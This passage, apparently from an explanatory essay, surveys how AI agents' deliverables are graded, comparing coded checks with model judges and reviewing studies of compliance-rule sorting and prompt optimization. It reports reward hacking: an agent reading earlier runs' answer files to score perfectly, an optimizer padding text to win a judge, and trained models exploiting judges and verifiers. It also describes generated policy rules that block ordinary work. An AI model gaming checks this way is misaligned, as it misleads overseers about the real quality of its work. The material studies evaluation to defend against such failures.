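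| A sales forecast | The totals add up and the formulas use the right cells | Whether the assumptions are sensible |

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults in roughly 400 evaluations of the launch agents. Of the deliverables, 17.6% had corrupted files, 35.7% were incomplete, 45.6% were of poor quality and 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed between pictures. A deliverable could have more than one fault, so between 36% and 53% were corrupted or incomplete. Programs could have caught many of those, including a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. But some missing parts are harder to detect, and poor quality was the most common fault.

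Patwardhan and colleagues found similar problems in GPT-5's files. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers told the model to convert its work to images and inspect them, and to write programs that look for blank pages and cut-off text. The squares disappeared and the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%. The model's win rate rose by only 5 percentage points, so most of its losses evidently had other causes.

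These checks are also easy to game when used alone. For example, repeating an 8-second clip sixty times produces a video of the right length.

Checking factual claims requires comparing them with the source files, which graders don't always do. In AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, model judges apply a rubric to business reports without seeing the files that the reports cite. They are told not to fail an item just because they can't open a source. A neatly cited but wrong figure can therefore pass unless the rubric contains the right one. A program could look up many such figures.

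### When the answer key is wrong

Professionals make mistakes too, and their mistakes are easiest to prove when a question has one right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers are numerical because using a model judge to decide whether two formulas are equivalent would add errors.

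GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right, but the researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, each disputed answer turned out to be correct, and the specialist's solution had a subtle error. Two other problems hadn't fully specified a convention, so the answer key now accepts each convention the agents chose.

Errors in an answer key matter more as agents improve. Suppose a key for 1,000 problems has 50 wrong answers, and an agent makes errors independently of the key and never gives the same wrong answer. An agent that solves half the problems disagrees with the key 525 times and is right in 25 of those cases (5%). An agent that solves 98% disagrees 69 times and is right in 49 of them (71%). Assuming that the key is right when the two disagree is therefore reasonable for the weaker agent but usually wrong for the stronger one.

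Reviewing only disagreements introduces its own bias, because it can raise an agent's score but not lower it. Errors shared by the agent and the answer key go unnoticed. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely. Still, the answers are hard to guess, so two separate derivations that reach the same number are good evidence that it is correct.

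They are weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, makes this point and says each update should include a check of the reference derivations and a record of what changed.

### When the model may know more than the grader

Chandra and colleagues could settle their disputes because a specialist can recheck a calculation line by line. The same approach works for other claims that are easier to check than to produce. If an agent's tax plan relies on an obscure rule, a grader who didn't know the rule can ask for the passage and read it. To avoid favoring either side, a reviewer can compare the two arguments without knowing which is the model's. A fluent argument can still persuade a reviewer who can't follow every step.

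Some disagreements, though, are about preference rather than knowledge. The client is the authority on whether a ring looks the way they wanted, and expertise doesn't make a model's opinion on that more correct. But the client may not know whether a stone will stay in its setting. A single verdict on the whole ring mixes the two questions, so it is better to have the client judge the appearance and a jeweller examine the setting.

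A professional's deliverable still works as a baseline when the agent's version is better, if evaluators can tell which is better. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest gradually replacing the human baseline with work from stronger models. That would leave room to measure further progress, but evaluators would still have to see the difference between two versions that are both better than a professional's.

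Results, such as whether a forecast was right or a website gained visitors, can sometimes provide a reference that doesn't depend on the grader's knowledge. But results take time, and they depend on luck and other people's decisions as well as the quality of the work. Mazeika and colleagues left out search-engine optimisation because nobody can evaluate it on the day it is delivered.

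## Contracts and regulations: sorting rules and settling disagreements between checks

Agents in banks, hospitals and law firms must also follow written rules, usually set outside the organization. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program with a calendar of public holidays can check whether the firm met the deadline by comparing two dates. It takes judgment to decide whether a conflict is material, meaning important enough to affect a client's decision.

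The firm breaks the rule only if the conflict is material and the disclosure is late or missing, so

$$\text{compliant} \iff \text{disclosed in time} \ \text{ or }\ \text{not material}.$$

A program can therefore check first whether each disclosure was on time. Only late or missing disclosures need a human or model to judge whether the conflict was material.

Dividing the rules wrongly causes different problems in each direction. A program that has to decide materiality might just search for the words "conflict of interest" and clear every disclosure that contains them. Rhodes calls this over-claiming, and like other false accepts, it is easy to overlook. Under-claiming wastes money by using a language model for work a program could do, such as comparing two dates, but the expense is easier to notice because it appears on the bill.

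People usually decide by hand which checks to give to code and which to a model judge. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, suggest using a parser to check the syntax of a diagram in the Mermaid language and a model judge to check its meaning. The system in *TellOnce* (2026), which turns a user's corrections of a coding agent into lasting rules, makes this choice automatically. It uses code for required fields, word limits and fixed values, and a model for rules that need interpretation. If it can't validate any check for a rule, it gives the rule to the agent as guidance only.

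### Four models sort 832 conditions

A large firm may face thousands of rules, so it would be convenient if models could sort them. Rhodes had Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B label 832 conditions as either checkable by a fixed procedure or needing judgment, with no option to be unsure. Of these conditions, 175 come from the EU AI Act, 56 from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, and 73 from the rule-set of a working credit agent. The other 528 are 328 synthetic conditions and 200 clear cases from two older benchmarks.

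The models agreed almost perfectly on the clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92–0.99 for each pair. On the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA, kappa was only 0.20–0.50, and all four models gave the same label to 39% of them.

The low figures don't mean that the models were guessing. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 conditions checkable and Llama called 145 checkable, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. The two models gave the same label to 53.2% of the conditions, and chance alone would produce 41.8%, so

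$$\kappa = \frac{0.532 - 0.418}{1 - 0.418} \approx 0.20.$$

Even if all 41 had been on Llama's list, kappa would have reached only 0.23. The two models largely agree about which conditions are the most mechanical, but they use very different cutoffs.

These are the error rates, some of them worked out from Rhodes's other figures:

| Model | Regulations: judgment sent to code | Regulations: checkable sent to a judge | Agent's rules: judgment sent to code |
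|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was cautious with regulations but was the least cautious of the four models with the agent's own rules. All four were more inclined to say that code could check these rules than that it could check regulations. Rhodes thinks this is because the agent's rules look mechanical. One forbids the agent to set the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. Code can easily read the field, but the agent fills it in, and only the conversation shows whether the customer consented.

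The evidence for this shared error is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Only 24 of the agent's conditions count as needing judgment, and the rule-set assigns 20 of those to both code and a judge. A model that classified one of those 20 as checkable was arguably half right. If all 20 count as checkable, only four judgment conditions remain. GPT-4o got three of them wrong, and Opus got one wrong.

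More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but didn't make them reliable. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples, the share of AI Act conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. But the models were right on 57.7% of the 71 regulatory conditions that became unanimous, while a program that called every condition checkable would have been right on 74.6%. With eight different examples, which were also correct, the models were right on 75.9% of the conditions that became unanimous. Nearly all the mistakes sent checkable conditions to a judge, which is the less harmful kind of error.

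Some models also contradicted themselves, which is Rhodes's reply to the objection that the regulations may be ambiguous and people might disagree about them too. When a program reworded the contested conditions without changing their meaning, GPT-4o changed 44% of its labels and Opus 33%, compared with 7% and 5% on conditions where the models had agreed. Llama showed no such difference. One person also sorted 53 FINRA rules by hand, and the models' agreement on these was again low, but a single person's labels can't show whether people would agree with each other.

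Two other limits matter more. A language model assigned most of the reference labels for the regulations, so some answers counted as errors may be correct. The four models are also all old. Rhodes added a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which sent 92% of the agent's judgment conditions to code, but a model that small is weak evidence of what current frontier models would do.

### Testing the check instead of the label

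Rhodes's remedy, a procedure called COVER, uses the models' labels only to nominate conditions, starting with those that all four models label checkable. These nominations matched the reference labels for 32 of 33 regulatory conditions and 34 of 41 conditions from the agent's rules. However, requiring unanimity missed 79% of the regulatory conditions that code could have checked.

A model then writes a check for the condition, and COVER accepts the check only if it passes four tests:

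- The check can't just pass the question back to a model through a field like `conflict_is_material`.
- It has to use records that the agent can't write, such as the mail server's log.
- Changing a value must be able to change the verdict. For example, moving the sending date a week later should turn a pass into a fail.
- Rewording the record without changing the facts must leave the verdict the same.

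If a check fails any of these tests, or crashes, the condition goes to a judge. The consent rule fails the second test because the agent writes the field itself.

An earlier version of COVER compared each new check with a model judge and accepted the check if their verdicts matched on a set of cases. If the judge treats every conflict worth more than $10,000 as material, a program that compares the amount with 10,000 will match it every time. This agreement shows that the judge is predictable, but deciding whether a conflict is material still requires more than comparing numbers.

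Rhodes tried the earlier version on 173 conditions from the AI Act. It accepted 43, of which 34 were checkable. But for 16 of the 43, the judge had returned the same verdict on every case, so a program that always returned that verdict would have matched it. Of the other 27, 18 were checkable (67%), barely more than the 62% among all conditions on which the judge's verdict varied. Checks that matched the judge well on one set of cases tended to match it on new ones, so the comparison helped predict agreement with the judge, but not whether a condition was checkable.

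The final version is also unproven so far. Rhodes ran it on the credit agent's 73 conditions with 36 synthetic records. It accepted 20 conditions, 17 of them correctly (85%), compared with 83% for unanimity alone. It left many more conditions to a judge than unanimity alone did, but it rejected five of the seven that the four models had wrongly nominated.

A remaining weakness is that a model still fills in some of the fields by reading the conversation. The value of `agent_gave_restructuring_advice` depends entirely on the model's judgment of whether the conversation amounts to advice, even though the field looks like a fact. In Rhodes's tests, the model filled in this field the same way every time, so running it again wouldn't reveal the problem.

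Sending a condition to a model judge helps only if the judge is accurate. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated flight-booking agent with 20 company policies. Programs checked 16 of them, and a model judge originally checked the other four, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases under these four policies and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.985), which suggests that people can agree on the answer even when a condition needs judgment. The judge matched their labels in only 39.6% of cases.

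Mishra and colleagues trained another model to find violations, and it learned to exploit the judge. During one training run, the number of missing confirmations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but a coded check verified none of them. The researchers rescored everything with coded checks for all four policies, but they warn that these checks may miss violations that depend on meaning.

### What went wrong in Wahi's systems

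Sorting the conditions prevents some disputes, because the date check and the materiality judge test different conditions. But two checks can still give conflicting results on the same piece of work, and then someone has to decide which result to accept.

Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that a fixed check should prevail when it disagrees with a model judge. Wahi bases this on months of running systems that improve their own prompts. One model rewrites another's instructions, and the system keeps the change if the score on a set of cases doesn't drop. Nine of the ten sets involve contracts and compliance documents, and the tenth involves rating code quality. The paper is a field report by one author on systems that outsiders can't inspect. Most of the sets have fewer than 20 cases, the scores come from single runs, and all the models belong to one family.

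Wahi counts eleven types of failure (the headings list twelve) and groups them into biased judges, faulty scoring programs, wrong labels and reward hacking. In one contract, an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term, and the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. In another system, the optimizer filled explanations with the judge's preferred terms. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

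In the most dramatic failure, an agent scored 47 out of 47 on contract analysis when it could read files from earlier runs that contained the expected answers. Without file access it scored 68.1%. The same thing happened on five other sets, where scores without file access ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. The perfect scores revealed the problem because one of the 47 expected answers was wrong. It required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no agent would do without seeing the answer. Wahi now deliberately includes such impossible cases and treats a perfect score as a warning sign.

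Removing the files and the access to them stopped this cheating. A better judge or an exact text comparison wouldn't have stopped it, because the agent was submitting the expected answers.

### How deleting a rubric reduced the error

In an early version of the code-rating system, a model rated software projects from 1 to 5, and the optimizer rewrote the model's instructions to reduce the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's ratings and human ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The model then returned ordinary prose without any of the expected ratings, and the program that read its replies recorded a 3 for everything. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the empty rubric.

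A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose people rate three projects 2, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 4, 4 and 5. The two errors are

$$\frac{2+1+1}{3} \approx 1.33 \quad\text{for the judge, and}\quad \frac{1+0+1}{3} \approx 0.67 \quad\text{for a constant 3}.$$

The judge's scores are too high, but they at least show which project is best. The constant has half the judge's error but contains no information about the code.

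No model judge approved this change, although Wahi uses the case to argue that model judges shouldn't have the final say. The program that substituted a 3 was deterministic, and so was the rule that adopted whichever prompt had the lower error. A fixed rule that counts an unreadable reply as a failure would have stopped the change. Wahi is also inconsistent about how the error was found, writing that only a human audit caught it but listing it in a table among 13 changes that the automatic gates rejected or reversed.

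Faulty programs caused other failures on the list. When one prompt change made an agent return its findings as a list instead of a single object, the scoring script crashed, even though the findings were correct. An import program labelled a contract compliant because a particular piece of text was missing from its records, although the reviewer had described a violation. The contract lacked legally required tax clauses, and the agent had correctly said so. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to match the wrong label.

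### The case for a mechanical veto

In Wahi's current design, a proposed change must first pass mechanical checks. It can add at most one example and usually edit at most two instructions, it can't tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the prompt must keep its output format. A model judge then reviews whether the change is sensible and general. The system applies the change only if it passes both the checks and the review, so the judge can't overrule a mechanical rejection. The system then keeps the change only if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall.

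The effect is easy to calculate if the two checks make errors independently. Take the check from the worked example at the start, which accepts 20% of bad work and rejects 5% of good work, and add a judge that accepts 30% of bad work and rejects 10% of good work. If half of all submissions are good, the possible arrangements compare as follows:

| Who has to approve | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected | Share of accepted work that is good |
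|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed check alone | 20% | 5% | 83% |
| Both | 6% | 14.5% | 93% |
| Either one | 44% | 0.5% | 69% |

The last row shows the results when the judge can overturn rejections. A veto blocks more bad work, but it always blocks more good work too.

The argument for a veto is stronger when another model is writing text to win the judge's approval. In Wahi's system, the optimizer can revise a rejected change up to three times after receiving the objections. Better phrasing doesn't help it meet a mechanical check such as a limit of one example. The mechanical checks also use almost no compute. In one run on 100 cases, proposing and reviewing a change took about 15,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while testing it took about 45 million.

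Wahi records 13 interventions in about 50 rounds. Six were changes that the judge had approved but that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the cases, rather than the mechanical checks, caught these six. On the two sets with free-form answers, a model judge decides whether each case passes, so the final gate there is a fixed comparison of a judge's verdicts.

*Local-First RSI* (Wang and Kong, 2026) compares a deterministic gate with a judge more directly. The system rewrites a prompt for condensing text, and the deterministic score measures how many required items remain in the condensed text. In three runs, Wang and Kong planted 11 fake improvements that used flattering phrases or copied rubric vocabulary to win a judge's approval. The deterministic gate accepted none of them, while a 32-billion-parameter judge running on the same laptop accepted eight. Each run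 also included one genuine improvement, which the gate always chose and the judge never did.

This result follows partly from the test's design. The deterministic score also defined which improvements were genuine, and the fake ones were designed to exploit the judge. The test did not include a prompt that lists the required items without producing a usable summary, and such a prompt might have passed the gate. It also covered only one kind of synthetic task.

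### Good work that a fixed rule blocks

A veto can reject correct work if the check behind it is flawed. Wahi's compliance systems compare the passage an agent quotes with the passage a reviewer marked. They divide the number of words the two passages share by the number of distinct words across both, and require at least 0.5. If the reviewer marked 30 different words and the agent quotes only the 14 that matter, the correct answer scores 14/30, or 0.47, and fails. A hidden test that requires one particular function name can fail correct code in the same way.

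The mechanical checks on prompt changes had a similar flaw. The optimizer's instructions allowed up to four edits and three examples, but the checks rejected any change with more than two edits or one example. According to Wahi, two of the 13 recorded interventions fit this pattern, so the checks may have rejected changes that followed the optimizer's instructions.

Translating written policies into code produces many more such faults. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn airline and retail policies into rules that block an agent's forbidden actions. Structural defects appeared in 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could start. Another rule would have required the customer's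 approval to look up a flight's status.

A program can find such contradictions by comparing each rule with the list of tools. To find rules that seem reasonable but block ordinary work, Yu and colleagues replayed recorded runs of an agent working without rules and counted how many actions in the successful runs each rule would have refused. During development, one rule refused 95.9% of them. In the final test, they set the threshold for flagging a rule at 90%. The worst rule refused 83.3% of the calls to a tool that agents had used only six times, so it was not flagged. A successful run can also contain a real violation, so a person still has to check what the rule blocked.

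Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, turned a written policy of 88 rules for a medical-records agent into code, after another team had coded 23 of them by hand. In one replay of ordinary tasks, the code blocked all 89 runs that tried to write to a patient's record. Many of those blocks may have been correct, since the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and ask for confirmation. But a system that blocks every write can't do its job, and Mondl et al. measured only how much of the policy the code covered. They also warn, based on field testing, that developers respond to overly narrow policies by turning the protection off.

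### When the judge should get a second look

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite arrangement to Wahi's for mathematical answers. If the rule-based checker accepts an answer, that decision is final, and if it rejects the answer, a model checks it again. This suits rule-based checkers because more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because of an unexpected format. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of about 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct.

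When Huang and colleagues trained a model with the second look, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 with the rules alone. But the model also learned to exploit some verifiers that had extra training for the job, by producing patterns that they wrongly accepted.

Whether a failed check should be a veto depends on what the failure means. A veto is appropriate when no acceptable work could fail the check, as with a file that won't open or a material conflict that the firm disclosed late, on the fifth business day. If the program's calendar omits a public holiday, the firm should correct the calendar and run the check again rather than let a judge override the result, because the judge could then also excuse disclosures that really were late.

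When a check only approximates what people want, as word overlap does, a rejection is better treated as a reason for a second review. The second reviewer should be one the optimizer can't learn to exploit, such as a person or a model judge whose verdicts don't feed back into training. How to treat a rejection also depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A bank might reasonably accept a veto that sometimes blocks legitimate payments, because a wrongly blocked payment usually causes a delay, while a wrongly approved one may never be recovered.

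A check that crashes hasn't given a verdict. Wahi's early system turned unreadable replies into a rating of 3, which helped a broken prompt, and a crash in the scoring script could turn correct findings into a score of zero. COVER sends the question to a judge instead, which is safer.
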